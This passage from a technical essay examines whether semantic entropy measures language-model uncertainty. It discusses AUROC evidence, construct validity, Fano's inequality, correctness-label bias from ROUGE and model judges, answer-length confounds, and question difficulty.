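| Qwen 2.5 14B | 65% | 0.767 | 0.793 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 0.847 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 0.731 | 0.921 |

GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors, so its AUROC for semantic entropy has a standard error of about 0.05 by the usual approximation. The low figure may therefore be partly due to chance.

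The study also included two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. Their token probabilities aren't available, so the study left out semantic entropy and used four other sampling-consistency methods. It rated each method by how much accuracy improves when one discards the answers to which the method gave the highest scores, where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. The methods reached 0.44 to 0.75 for GPT-5.4 and 0.34 to 0.62 for GPT-5.6, so disagreement among samples still predicts errors in these models.

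Results are less even outside factual questions. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested small models on trivia, school mathematics and programming. In most of their runs the models answered directly, without writing out any reasoning first. The AUROCs for semantic entropy were:

| Model | TriviaQA (trivia) | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
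| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, reasoning first | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The mathematics results for direct answers are weak evidence, because the models got nearly every problem wrong and left few right answers to compare. When Qwen3 1.7B reasoned before answering, it solved far more problems and the AUROC rose to 0.74. Semantic entropy failed more clearly on programming, where the models solved a fair share of the problems but semantic entropy predicted which ones only about as well as chance.

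Semantic entropy also doesn't always beat simpler measures. For Qwen3 4B on trivia, it scored 0.75, while the probability of a single answer scored 0.85 and P(True) scored 0.86. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* compared several sampling-consistency methods, including semantic entropy, on 18 combinations of model and dataset, and the best existing method averaged only 0.68.

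### From predicting errors to measuring uncertainty

Farquhar and colleagues infer from their results that language models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than Kadavath and colleagues had argued, and add that the models "just don't know they know what they don't know". Inferring uncertainty from error prediction is common in the field. Duan and colleagues define uncertainty quantification as measuring a model's degree of doubt about its output, but they test it by how well it predicts errors, and describe a higher AUROC as "indicating a good uncertainty estimator".

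Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Semantic entropy is higher for wrong answers than for right ones.
2. The score comes from the model's own answers, without access to the correct ones.
3. The errors it catches come mostly from missing knowledge.
4. The best explanation of all this is that the answers vary because the model is uncertain.

The conclusion is that semantic entropy measures the model's uncertainty.

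Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl distinguished criterion validity from construct validity. A test has criterion validity if it predicts an outcome that people can observe separately, such as who will pass pilot training. It has construct validity if it measures an attribute, such as anxiety, that no single observable outcome defines.

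No single correlation can establish construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl wanted a theory of the attribute that makes many predictions: which groups should score differently, which other tests should give similar results, and how scores should change after an experience or treatment. When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the attribute, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may be badly designed.

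AUROC measures criterion validity, which here means how well semantic entropy predicts whether an answer is labeled correct. Uncertainty, in the sense of ignorance or doubt, is a construct, so it has to be inferred rather than observed directly. A model that lacks knowledge should make more errors, so a measure of uncertainty should, among other things, have a good AUROC. But many measures of things other than uncertainty would also have a good AUROC.

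Duan and colleagues' own method can't show whether a model is overconfident or uses phrases such as "very likely" differently from people, because it gives the phrases whatever numbers best predict whether the model's answers are right. For GPT-4o on science questions, "very likely" came out at 0.355, whereas people rate the phrase at 0.853. Duan and colleagues conclude that the model uses such phrases differently from people. But the fit could give the same number if GPT-4o meant exactly what people mean by "very likely" and was wrong much of the time when it wrote it.

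### Checking the premises

The first premise is well supported for short factual questions with one right answer, if the correctness labels are accurate. It doesn't hold for every kind of task, as the programming results show.

The second premise is nearly true. Semantic entropy uses no reference answers, but it relies on a clustering judge, usually a different model with its own knowledge. The inference from this premise is a larger problem. If a model's answers carry information about its errors, someone who looks at the answers can use that information, but the model may not have it in any usable form. Similarly, a bystander can see from an archer's scattered arrows that the next shot will probably miss, whether or not the archer expects to miss.

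Farquhar and colleagues noticed a version of this. In a separate experiment, they asked GPT-4 directly whether its claims were likely to be true. They remark that this should work very well if models have good self-knowledge, but semantic entropy did much better. They suggest that models don't know what they know, which would reconcile the two results. The spread of answers could also reveal something about the model that the model doesn't know in any sense.

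The results in *Why Don't You Know?* complicate both readings. Semantic entropy predicts errors better than the model's stated probability for Llama 3.1 8B, but much worse for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 seems to have had information about its errors that the spread of its answers didn't reflect. If "knowing what it doesn't know" means having such information, semantic entropy missed a good deal of it.

The third premise, that the errors come from missing knowledge, has only indirect support. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a trained classifier can learn to spot any kind of error, while semantic entropy can catch only arbitrary ones. Because semantic entropy still did better, they conclude that arbitrary errors must be one of the main kinds, and they call their figures a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. But the classifier may have done worse because it was simple and trained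 on 400 examples. GPT-4 marked each answer as right or wrong, and nobody recorded why the model made each error.

The decision to withhold the passages provides better support. The models made far fewer errors with the passages than without them, so missing information probably caused many of the errors. But the main experiments used only the version without passages, so they don't show whether the entropy of a given question falls when the model gets its passage back.

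### How much of the success is arithmetic

The last premise is that uncertainty best explains why semantic entropy predicts errors. Part of that predictive success follows from the definition of semantic entropy, so it needs no explanation.

Suppose that only one cluster is right and that the clustering judge makes no mistakes. The probability $q$ that a fresh sample, drawn at the same settings, is right is then the probability of the right cluster, which can't be greater than that of the largest cluster. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital 60 per cent of the time, Sydney 30 and Melbourne 10, at least 40 per cent of its fresh samples are wrong, whichever city is the capital.

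Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a statement about entropy. Let $e = 1 - q$ be the error rate of fresh samples and $K$ the number of possible clusters. The entropy splits into two parts, one for whether the sample is right and the other for which wrong cluster it falls in if it isn't:

$$H = h(e) + e\,H_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad h(e) = -e\log e - (1-e)\log(1-e)$$

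There are $K-1$ wrong clusters, so $H_{\text{wrong}}$, the entropy of the wrong answers among themselves, is at most $\log(K-1)$. Therefore

$$H \le h(e) + e\log(K-1)$$

With ten possible clusters and an entropy of 1.5 nats, at least about 38 per cent of fresh samples must be wrong, because the right-hand side is $0.66 + 0.83$, or about 1.5, at $e = 0.38$ and lower for any smaller $e$. The error rate is this low only if the right cluster has 62 per cent of the probability and the other nine share the rest equally. With a hundred possible clusters, the minimum falls to about 21 per cent, because a smaller amount of probability spread over more wrong answers can produce the same entropy.

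The limit is stricter for the ten sampled answers themselves. If six of them are right, the discrete score can't exceed 1.23, which it reaches when the other four all differ. A discrete score of 1.5 therefore means that at least half of the samples are wrong.

None of this depends on what produced the answers. It would also be true of answers drawn from a hat, which has no uncertainty. To the extent that high entropy predicts errors for this reason, its success is not evidence about what the model knows or doubts.

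But the arithmetic doesn't apply to the 2024 results, because Farquhar and colleagues computed the entropy from answers sampled at temperature 1 and graded a separate answer sampled at temperature 0.1. Suppose each answer is a single token, the right one has a probability of 0.62, and nine wrong ones have about 0.042 each. Sampling at temperature 0.1 raises these probabilities to the tenth power and rescales them. The model would then get almost none of its graded answers wrong, even though 38 per cent of its samples at temperature 1 would be wrong.

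So high entropy doesn't force the graded answer to be wrong. The study's result is a fact about the models, whose favoured answer is wrong more often when their samples vary. The calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues describe would produce this pattern, since it makes the leading cluster's share of the samples match how often that cluster is right. But it may not fully explain the result, because all six models in the 2024 study had further training, which often spoils calibration.

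Low entropy doesn't guarantee correct answers either. When the entropy is zero, Fano's inequality holds for any error rate, since ten identical answers can all be right or all be wrong. The inequality therefore doesn't guarantee even a better-than-chance AUROC. Suppose a model repeats a single wrong answer on each of 50 questions, and on 50 others spreads its answers as above and is right 62 per cent of the time. If we grade one fresh sample per question, we expect 69 wrong answers and 31 right ones. The AUROC is then 0.14, far below the chance level of 0.5, even though every high-entropy question satisfies the bound.

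We therefore still need to explain why models are mostly right when their sampled answers agree, and why the answer they favour is less reliable when those samples disagree.

### What a rival explanation has to match

The uncertainty interpretation explains both facts simply. A model usually repeats a fact it has learned. If it hasn't learned the fact, it has to guess, so its samples vary and its favoured answer is often wrong. If so, the score should work in any subject without adjustment, because a gap in knowledge leads to guessing in medicine and football alike.

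Farquhar and colleagues found much of this. Semantic entropy needs no examples of right and wrong answers, yet its average AUROC hardly changed from one model family to another. The trained classifier did worse when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, as one would expect of a score that relied on superficial features of a particular set of questions. Anyone who thinks semantic entropy measures something other than uncertainty has to explain why it transfers when the classifier doesn't.

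I think this is the best argument for the interpretation. It rules out some rival interpretations but not all of them, because other causes of error are also found across subjects. An obscure question is hard for most models in any field, so a score that tracked how hard questions are for models in general would also predict errors across subjects.

The argument also depends on nobody having fitted the score to each task, which is largely true of the original method. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) replaces the clustering judge with distances between numerical representations of the answers. It groups answers using two thresholds, chosen separately for each model and dataset to give the highest AUROC. This is a reasonable way to build an error detector, but it selects the grouping that best predicts errors, which may not be the one that best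 captures meaning. Good results across tasks then no longer show that the score works without labelled examples.

The programming results are harder to reconcile with the claim that semantic entropy measures a model's uncertainty. For Qwen3 1.7B answering directly, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.53 for semantic entropy. With only 164 problems both figures are rough, but they suggest that the model had some information about its errors that didn't appear in the entropy of its answers. A defender of the claim can reasonably blame the clustering judge. Ou and colleagues describe semantic entropy as using DeBERTa, a model trained to compare sentences, which may be unable to tell whether two programs do the same thing. In that case the model's uncertainty could be real but badly measured. A low AUROC alone doesn't show whether the judge or the theory is wrong, so testing this explanation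 would require checking the judge's groupings against what the programs do when run.

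## Correctness labels and answer length

Computing an AUROC requires labelling each answer right or wrong, and researchers rarely do this by hand. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 61 used an automatic correctness judge. Only 14 of the 61 compared that judge with human judgements. The judge's mistakes can make the measured AUROC differ from the true one, and how it differs depends on whether the mistakes are related to the score being tested.

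### Random label errors

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out both cases. Let $A$ be the AUROC under the true labels and $\hat A$ the AUROC under the judge's labels. Let $a$ be the share of the answers the judge marks right that really are right, and $b$ the share of the answers it marks wrong that are wrong.

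Every comparison pairs an answer marked right with one marked wrong. With probability $ab$ both labels are correct, and the answer marked wrong has the higher score with probability $A$. With probability $(1-a)(1-b)$ both labels are mistaken, so the pair is back to front and the probability is $1-A$. Otherwise the two answers are really both right or both wrong, and the comparison is a coin flip. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the score, then

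$$\hat A = ab\,A + (1-a)(1-b)(1-A) + \tfrac12\big[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\big]$$

which simplifies to

$$\hat A - 0.5 = (a+b-1)(A - 0.5)$$

Random mistakes therefore move every AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion. With $a = b = 0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.79 appears as 0.73. The ranking of methods stays the same as long as $a + b$ is greater than 1, although chance can change it in small samples.

The loss is larger for accurate models. Suppose a model is right 95 per cent of the time and the judge mislabels a random 2 per cent of answers. Then more than a quarter of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.79.

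### How length alone can look like skill

The formula fails when the judge's mistakes and the score have a common cause. Santilli and colleagues concentrate on answer length, which affects many automatic labels. A common way to label answers is ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer and the reference answer share in the same order. If the answer has $n$ words, the reference has $m$, and they share $\ell$, the usual version of the score is

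$$F_1 = \frac{2\ell}{n+m}$$

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate hallucination detectors, gives an example. The question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". A model answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." This has twelve words, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15, below the usual pass mark of 0.3. "It was 1813" would score 0.5 and pass. With a one-word reference, an answer longer than five words cannot pass.

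Suppose a model gives 100 three-word answers and 100 twelve-word answers to questions with one-word references. In each group, 60 answers are right, and the wrong ones share no words with the reference.

| Answers | Really right | Really wrong | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 short | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 100 long | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |

Length is unrelated to correctness here, so a score that rises or falls with length has a true AUROC of 0.5 as a predictor of errors. Under the ROUGE labels, each of the 60 answers marked right is shorter than the 100 long answers marked wrong and ties with the 40 short answers marked wrong. Counting each tie as half, the measured AUROC of a score that rises with length is $(100 + 20)/140$, or 0.86. A score that falls with length would get 0.14.

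The measured AUROC is too high if the judge tends to mark answers right when their uncertainty score is low, regardless of whether they are correct, and too low if it tends to mark such answers wrong. Answer length is one possible cause of this bias. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could be another, since they might raise a model's uncertainty score and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference.

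### What happened when researchers changed the labels

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods, including semantic entropy, on four datasets of factual questions and four models with about 7 billion parameters. They kept the answers and uncertainty scores fixed and changed only the correctness labels, using seven functions that measured text overlap, compared numerical representations of the texts, or used a language model as the judge. Four people also checked each of 450 answers.

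The ranking of the uncertainty methods changed with the correctness labels. Answer length, a baseline, was competitive with the other methods when text overlap determined the labels, but came last when models judged correctness. The model judges also agreed best with the human checkers, which supports the view that much of answer length's apparent success came from the text-overlap labels.

*The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE-L with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from three datasets, either with no solved examples in the prompt or with five. The study also tried three measures that ignore meaning entirely: the length of the graded answer, the average length of ten sampled answers, and the standard deviation of those ten lengths. The average AUROCs were:

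| Model and prompt | Labels | Semantic entropy | Answer length | Average length | Spread of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | ROUGE | 0.751 | 0.790 | 0.780 | 0.711 |
| Llama, no examples | Model judge | 0.760 | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.675 |
| Mistral, no examples | ROUGE | 0.782 | 0.908 | 0.864 | 0.556 |
| Mistral, no examples | Model judge | 0.712 | 0.644 | 0.645 | 0.530 |
| Llama, five examples | ROUGE | 0.742 | 0.692 | 0.731 | 0.755 |
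| Llama, five examples | Model judge | 0.773 | 0.671 | 0.721 | 0.751 |
| Mistral, five examples | ROUGE | 0.750 | 0.865 | 0.821 | 0.634 |
| Mistral, five examples | Model judge | 0.732 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.610 |

With correctness labels from ROUGE, at least one length measure beat semantic entropy in every setting. With labels from the model judge, semantic entropy beat the best length measure in every setting, by about 0.07 to 0.08 without examples but only 0.02 with them.

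For Mistral without examples, semantic entropy's score fell by 0.07 when the labels changed. For Llama, the average barely changed, partly because a fall on real Google searches (0.778 to 0.742) offset a rise on trivia (0.769 to 0.832). ROUGE marked down Mistral's answers more than Llama's. On the Google searches, it marked 7.8 per cent of Mistral's answers right, while the model judge marked 39.0 per cent right, so ROUGE must have rejected at least four-fifths of the answers that the judge accepted.

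Other methods depended far more on the labels. Perplexity is based on the average token probability of a single answer, and its score fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on the same questions. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a drop of 45.9 per cent, but that divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to 0.852, the drop is 31 per cent.

Part of the evidence for trusting the model judge over ROUGE comes from 200 answers that three people checked. The judge's agreement with them was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE. The sample was deliberately weighted towards answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers. Santilli and colleagues also concluded that a model judge is more trustworthy than ROUGE, and their evidence is better because they chose questions at random.

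Biased labels therefore don't account for semantic entropy's success. Kuhn and colleagues graded answers with ROUGE in 2023, but GPT-4 graded the answers behind the *Nature* results, and semantic entropy still reaches an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77 here under a model judge. Word count is a bigger problem for the uncertainty interpretation. It can reach 0.72, so an AUROC of that size is weak evidence that a score measures anything about a model's knowledge.

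### Why length sometimes survives a better judge

Length came last under model judges in the study by Santilli and colleagues but stayed competitive in *The Illusion of Progress*. These results conflict less than they seem to, since a method can come last among several and still beat chance. Santilli and colleagues also tested only the length of a single answer, while the stronger length measures in *The Illusion of Progress* mostly used ten samples. The spread of those lengths is itself a crude measure of consistency among samples, since ten samples that all read "Paris" have no spread and ten different guesses usually have some. Its success therefore doesn't count against the idea that disagreement among samples predicts errors.

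The prompts also differed. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which keeps answers similar in length. *The Illusion of Progress* asked for answers "as briefly as possible", but the models often didn't follow this instruction, so some answers were a single word and others ran past 100 tokens. Length can separate right answers from wrong ones only if it varies. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, length had an AUROC of 0.782 overall but 0.449 on narrowly targeted questions, where all the answers were short.

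Refusals probably contributed too, because *The Illusion of Progress* counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer. With five examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of 3,610 Google searches, more than a quarter of the answers counted as wrong for it on that dataset. A refusal usually takes a sentence, while a correct answer in the format of the examples takes a word or two, so the two are easy to tell apart by length. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral refused only 11 of 3,842 trivia questions in the same setting and average length still had an AUROC of 0.750.

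Some of the link between length and error is therefore probably real. A longer answer offers more chances for a mistake, and in mathematics a longer solution is also a sign of a harder problem. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) found that models' accuracy on school mathematics fell as their answers got longer, while the quality of their translations hardly depended on length.

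They use this difference to correct uncertainty scores. For translation, they fit a straight line that predicts the score $u$ from the answer's length $L$ and keep only what the line doesn't predict:

$$u' = u - (\alpha L + \beta)$$

For mathematics and summarisation, they then add back the part of the length effect that also predicts quality, because the first correction alone would discard useful information on those tasks. Length can predict quality, so a fall in AUROC after removing its effect doesn't show that the original score was spurious.

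### How length can enter semantic entropy

*The Illusion of Progress* reports that semantic entropy correlated with answer length at 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral. Some of this correlation may come from the 2023 formula, which averages $-\log P$ over clusters. Without length normalisation, if every token has a probability of 0.9, a cluster that holds only a five-token answer (probability 0.59) contributes 0.53 to the average, and one that holds only a twenty-token answer (probability 0.12) contributes 2.11. Longer answers then score as more uncertain even though every token has the same probability.

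The 2024 formula rescales the cluster probabilities so that they add up to one, which changes the effect of answer length. Two clusters with one answer each, one short and one long, now get shares of 0.83 and 0.17. The entropy is 0.46 instead of the 0.69 of an even split, only because the answers differ in length.

Length normalisation fixes this example but can introduce the opposite bias. Suppose a model is unsure of a date and gives "1813" a probability of 0.3. If it answers with the date alone, the normalised weight is 0.3. If it writes the twelve-word sentence about Jane Austen, and each of the other eleven words is a single token with a probability of 0.99, the weight rises to 0.90 because the predictable words raise the average. Vashurin and colleagues observed such a reversal in translation, where the unnormalised score rose with length while two normalised scores fell. They didn't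 test semantic entropy, but its main version uses the same kind of average.

In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) conclude that length normalisation is harmful in nearly all the settings they tried, and suggest that this could explain why discrete semantic entropy does well. Their results on question answering don't fit this explanation. Averaged over several model judges, semantic entropy was among the best three of 14 methods in 56 per cent of comparisons with length normalisation, and in 12.5 per cent without it. Answer length was among the best three in 31 per cent.

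Discrete semantic entropy avoids both problems because it doesn't use token probabilities. It performs about as well as the main version, so distorted probabilities can't explain much of the method's success.

But length can also affect the clusters, because longer answers contain more claims that could differ. If two samples agree on each detail with probability 0.9, independently, they agree completely 90 per cent of the time with one detail and 59 per cent of the time with five. A model that is equally sure of every detail therefore gets a higher entropy score when it gives more of them. Long refusals can also raise the score, because clustering judges tend to put differently worded refusals in separate clusters, according to an audit cited in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026). Both effects also apply to the discrete variant.

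These effects may be small for short factual answers. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) computed a confidence score from how concentrated the model's probabilities are at the first meaningful token of its answer. The calculation doesn't use the number of tokens that follow. This score had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for the share of samples that meant the same as the model's main answer, and the two scores were fairly strongly correlated.

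Gabriel and Wang still found that longer answers had slightly lower confidence, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.25. After they controlled for correctness, the correlation almost vanished on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame. On trivia, a correlation of about −0.18 remained for two of the three models. This suggests that a score closely related to agreement among samples can predict errors without relying much on length. The evidence is indirect because they tested the first-token score, not the agreement itself, for a length effect.

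A more direct test would compare right and wrong answers of the same length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) built such test sets for questions that come with source documents, by matching right and wrong answers within narrow ranges of length. On these sets, length alone had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530, so any score that did clearly better had to reflect something other than length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) split answers into five length groups and computed the AUROC within each. This is a weaker control because lengths still vary within a group, and it doesn't help when nearly every answer reaches the generation limit.

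Controlling for length can show that a score depends on it even when the two seem unrelated. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3 8B's solutions to math problems. The count predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after controlling for length.

### Two kinds of judging error

A model judge that agrees well with people can still distort a comparison. It can mark a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, and the effect of either mistake depends on the score of the answer in question:

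| Mistake | Answer has low entropy | Answer has high entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer marked wrong | Lowers the AUROC | Raises it |
| Wrong answer marked right | Raises it | Lowers it |

Two judges that make the same number of mistakes can therefore give different AUROCs. A judge can also bias a comparison in favour of one uncertainty method when the judge's mistakes fall on answers that the methods score differently.

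Ilia and Aziz studied this with human labels as the standard. Four small models answered 100 trivia questions and 200 questions from a dataset that includes ambiguous ones. The researchers computed seven uncertainty scores, including discrete semantic entropy, and sorted the automatic judges into good, medium and bad by their agreement with a person. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, the average AUROCs were:

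| Score | Human labels | Good judges | Medium judges | Bad judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Share of samples that don't contradict the answer | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

When humans label which answers are correct, the model's stated confidence predicts wrong answers much better than semantic entropy does. The gap is half as large when good automatic judges do the labeling, and semantic entropy does better when the judges are bad. Ilia and Aziz also found, in most of their experiments, that judging errors lowered the scores of the best methods most.

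Random labelling mistakes would produce some of this, since they lower an AUROC of 0.92 more than one of 0.69. But they wouldn't put semantic entropy ahead, except by chance. With only 100 questions per combination, chance may play some part. Ilia and Aziz also point to the pattern of mistakes. When they labelled answers with ROUGE-L at a low pass mark, the mistakes helped and hurt semantic entropy's score roughly equally, but lowered that of stated confidence. A finding that semantic entropy reveals more about errors than the model can state may therefore depend on how the answers were judged.

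### Using one model to cluster and grade

The clustering judge decides whether two sampled answers mean the same thing, and the correctness judge decides whether an answer means the same as the reference. Because these tasks are so similar, a model that does both may make the same mistake twice. Santilli and colleagues warn that this could inflate a method's AUROC, though they expect the effect to be limited because good judges rarely make mistakes.

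*The Illusion of Progress* criticises ROUGE with two examples that also show how this could happen. In one, the question is what a topographic map shows, and the reference answer is "relief". Suppose a model answers "elevation" in five samples, "relief" in the other five, and "elevation" in the graded answer. A judge that misses the equivalence splits the samples into two clusters, which gives an entropy of 0.69 instead of zero, and marks the graded answer wrong. Semantic entropy then appears to have predicted an error, although the model made none and all its answers meant the same thing.

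A judge that is too lenient can also create a false success. The other question asks how many episodes a television season had, and the correct answer is 24. If the judge treats "23 episodes" and "24 episodes" as equivalent, it puts both in one cluster and marks 23 as correct. The evaluation then records a wrong answer with varied samples as a right answer with zero entropy.

For sentence-length answers, the *Nature* study used GPT-3.5 to cluster answers and GPT-4 to judge correctness. These are different models, but they come from the same developer and may make some of the same mistakes. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* takes a similar precaution with a method that learns from labelled answers, using a Qwen model to label the training data and a Llama model to label the test data.

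Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC separately under several judges and prompts and averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured AUROC could reach 0.04, which is as large as many reported differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved that deviation. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the judges share. For tasks such as programming, Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest running tests on the answer instead of using a judge. Where no such test exists, Ilia and Aziz recommend checking the ranking of methods against human labels. In their experiments, about 100 labelled answers were enough to tell good judges from bad ones.

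## Question difficulty

Even with perfect correctness labels, a score can predict a model's errors without measuring anything about that model, because some questions are hard for nearly every model.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones. A score gives every easy question a 0 and every hard question a 1. There are 80 wrong answers and 120 right ones, which makes 9,600 pairs:

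| Wrong answer to | Right answer to | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a hard question | an easy question | 70 × 90 = 6,300 | 1 | 6,300 |
| a hard question | a hard question | 70 × 30 = 2,100 | ½ | 1,050 |
| an easy question | an easy question | 10 × 90 = 900 | ½ | 450 |
| an easy question | a hard question | 10 × 30 = 300 | 0 | 0 |

The AUROC is 7,800/9,600, or 0.81, slightly above the 0.79 that semantic entropy averaged in the 2024 experiments. Within either the easy or the hard group, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score doesn't help predict which of the hard questions the model will get wrong.

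### Hard for this model or hard for most models

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for the case where a model answers each question several times. If $\lambda$ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

A score with one value per question ties on every pair of answers from the same question, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. If each question has only one graded answer, there are no such pairs, so $\lambda$ is zero and the AUROC depends only on how the score ranks questions.

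The 2024 experiments had one entropy score and one graded answer per question. Their AUROC therefore measures only how well semantic entropy ranks questions, and a score that ranks them well must track some kind of difficulty. But a question can be hard for one model in particular or for models in general. If semantic entropy measures a model's uncertainty, it should track what is hard for that model, since a model that never learned a fact should be unsure of it even if every other model learned it. The rival explanation is that entropy tracks only what is hard for models in general.

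How difficult a question is for a single model predicts that model's errors very well. Bulut took 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems, and predicted whether each answer was right from the share of the model's other answers to the same problem that were right. This predictor uses neither the text of the problem nor the answer being judged, and for most problems it had only one other answer to use, but its AUROC was 0.873.

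Some scores that seem to track the progress of an answer depend instead on the question. Bulut reconstructed a published classifier that predicts, from a model's internal state after four tokens, whether the model will solve a problem. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, no better than chance, when comparing attempts at the same problem. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a weaker effect of the same kind with four measures of how concentrated a model's token probabilities are. In all five models they tested, each measure was better at ranking questions by how often the model solved them than at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question.

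Pooling several datasets can also make questions differ in difficulty. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) gave every task the average difficulty of its benchmark, combined that with an estimate of each model's ability, and predicted success with an AUROC of 0.806. Such a score can't rank two tasks from the same benchmark. Much of the AUROC came from the ability estimates, since giving every task the same difficulty still yielded 0.715. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the AUROC separately for each dataset and model.

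### How closely entropy follows population difficulty

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, compared semantic entropy directly with difficulty for other models. They gave eight models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, 500 problems from each of two sets of mathematics problems, HARP and E2H-AMC. The population difficulty of a problem is the share of a reference group of models that get it wrong. When they studied a particular model $m$, they left it out of the group, so that its own mistakes wouldn't count towards the difficulty they were comparing with its entropy:

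$$\hat D_{-m}(p) = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{m' \neq m} \mathbf{1}[\,m' \text{ gets problem } p \text{ wrong}\,]$$

They computed discrete semantic entropy from seven samples at temperature 0.7, for four models on each set. They also measured solution length in tokens, and mean token entropy, which is how spread out the next-token probabilities are on average over the whole solution. A fourth measure, rewording inconsistency, is the share of answer pairs that fail to match when the model answers seven rewordings of the problem. The table gives average rank correlations with population difficulty, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation:

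| Measure | E2H-AMC | HARP | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.437 | 0.138 |
| Solution length | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.535 | 0.211 |
| Rewording inconsistency | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.486 | 0.179 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.142 | 0.164 |

The correlation for semantic entropy was positive for every model on both sets, between 0.46 and 0.58. So the spread of one model's answers helps considerably in predicting whether other models will fail. Solution length helps about as much, and a model can write a long solution without being uncertain. Mean token entropy helps much less, possibly because it averages over every token, including formatting and routine steps.

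Bao and colleagues point to the correlation among right answers and conclude that semantic entropy and the other stronger measures capture information about difficulty beyond their ability to predict the model's own errors. That is a fair description, but the information may still reflect the model's uncertainty. They graded one answer per problem, which the model gave at temperature 0. A problem that the model would solve in 95 per cent of random samples and one that it would solve in 55 per cent will usually both count as right. The second has higher entropy, and more of the other models probably fail it. Ruling out this explanation would require comparing problems that the model solves equally often over many samples.

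The low figure among wrong answers is also hard to interpret as evidence against the idea that entropy simply measures difficulty, because the figures for solution length and rewording inconsistency dropped in the same way. All three probably dropped because the problems one model gets wrong are mostly hard for the other models too, which leaves less difference in difficulty to detect.

Population difficulty is itself a rough measure. Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and compared the groups' difficulty rankings. The median correlation was 0.82 on E2H-AMC but only 0.46 on HARP. Noise in the difficulty scores weakens their correlation with other measures, so the true correlation on HARP is probably stronger than the measured 0.51.

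The difficulty that models share is not entirely a property of the questions either. Its correlation with human difficulty ratings was 0.54 on E2H-AMC and 0.35 on HARP. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) likewise found that models' difficulty estimates are closer to one another than to the difficulty people experience. The same questions may be hard for different models partly because their training data overlaps. For example, a factual question may be hard for most models because few of them have learned the fact.

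### Predicting errors from the question alone

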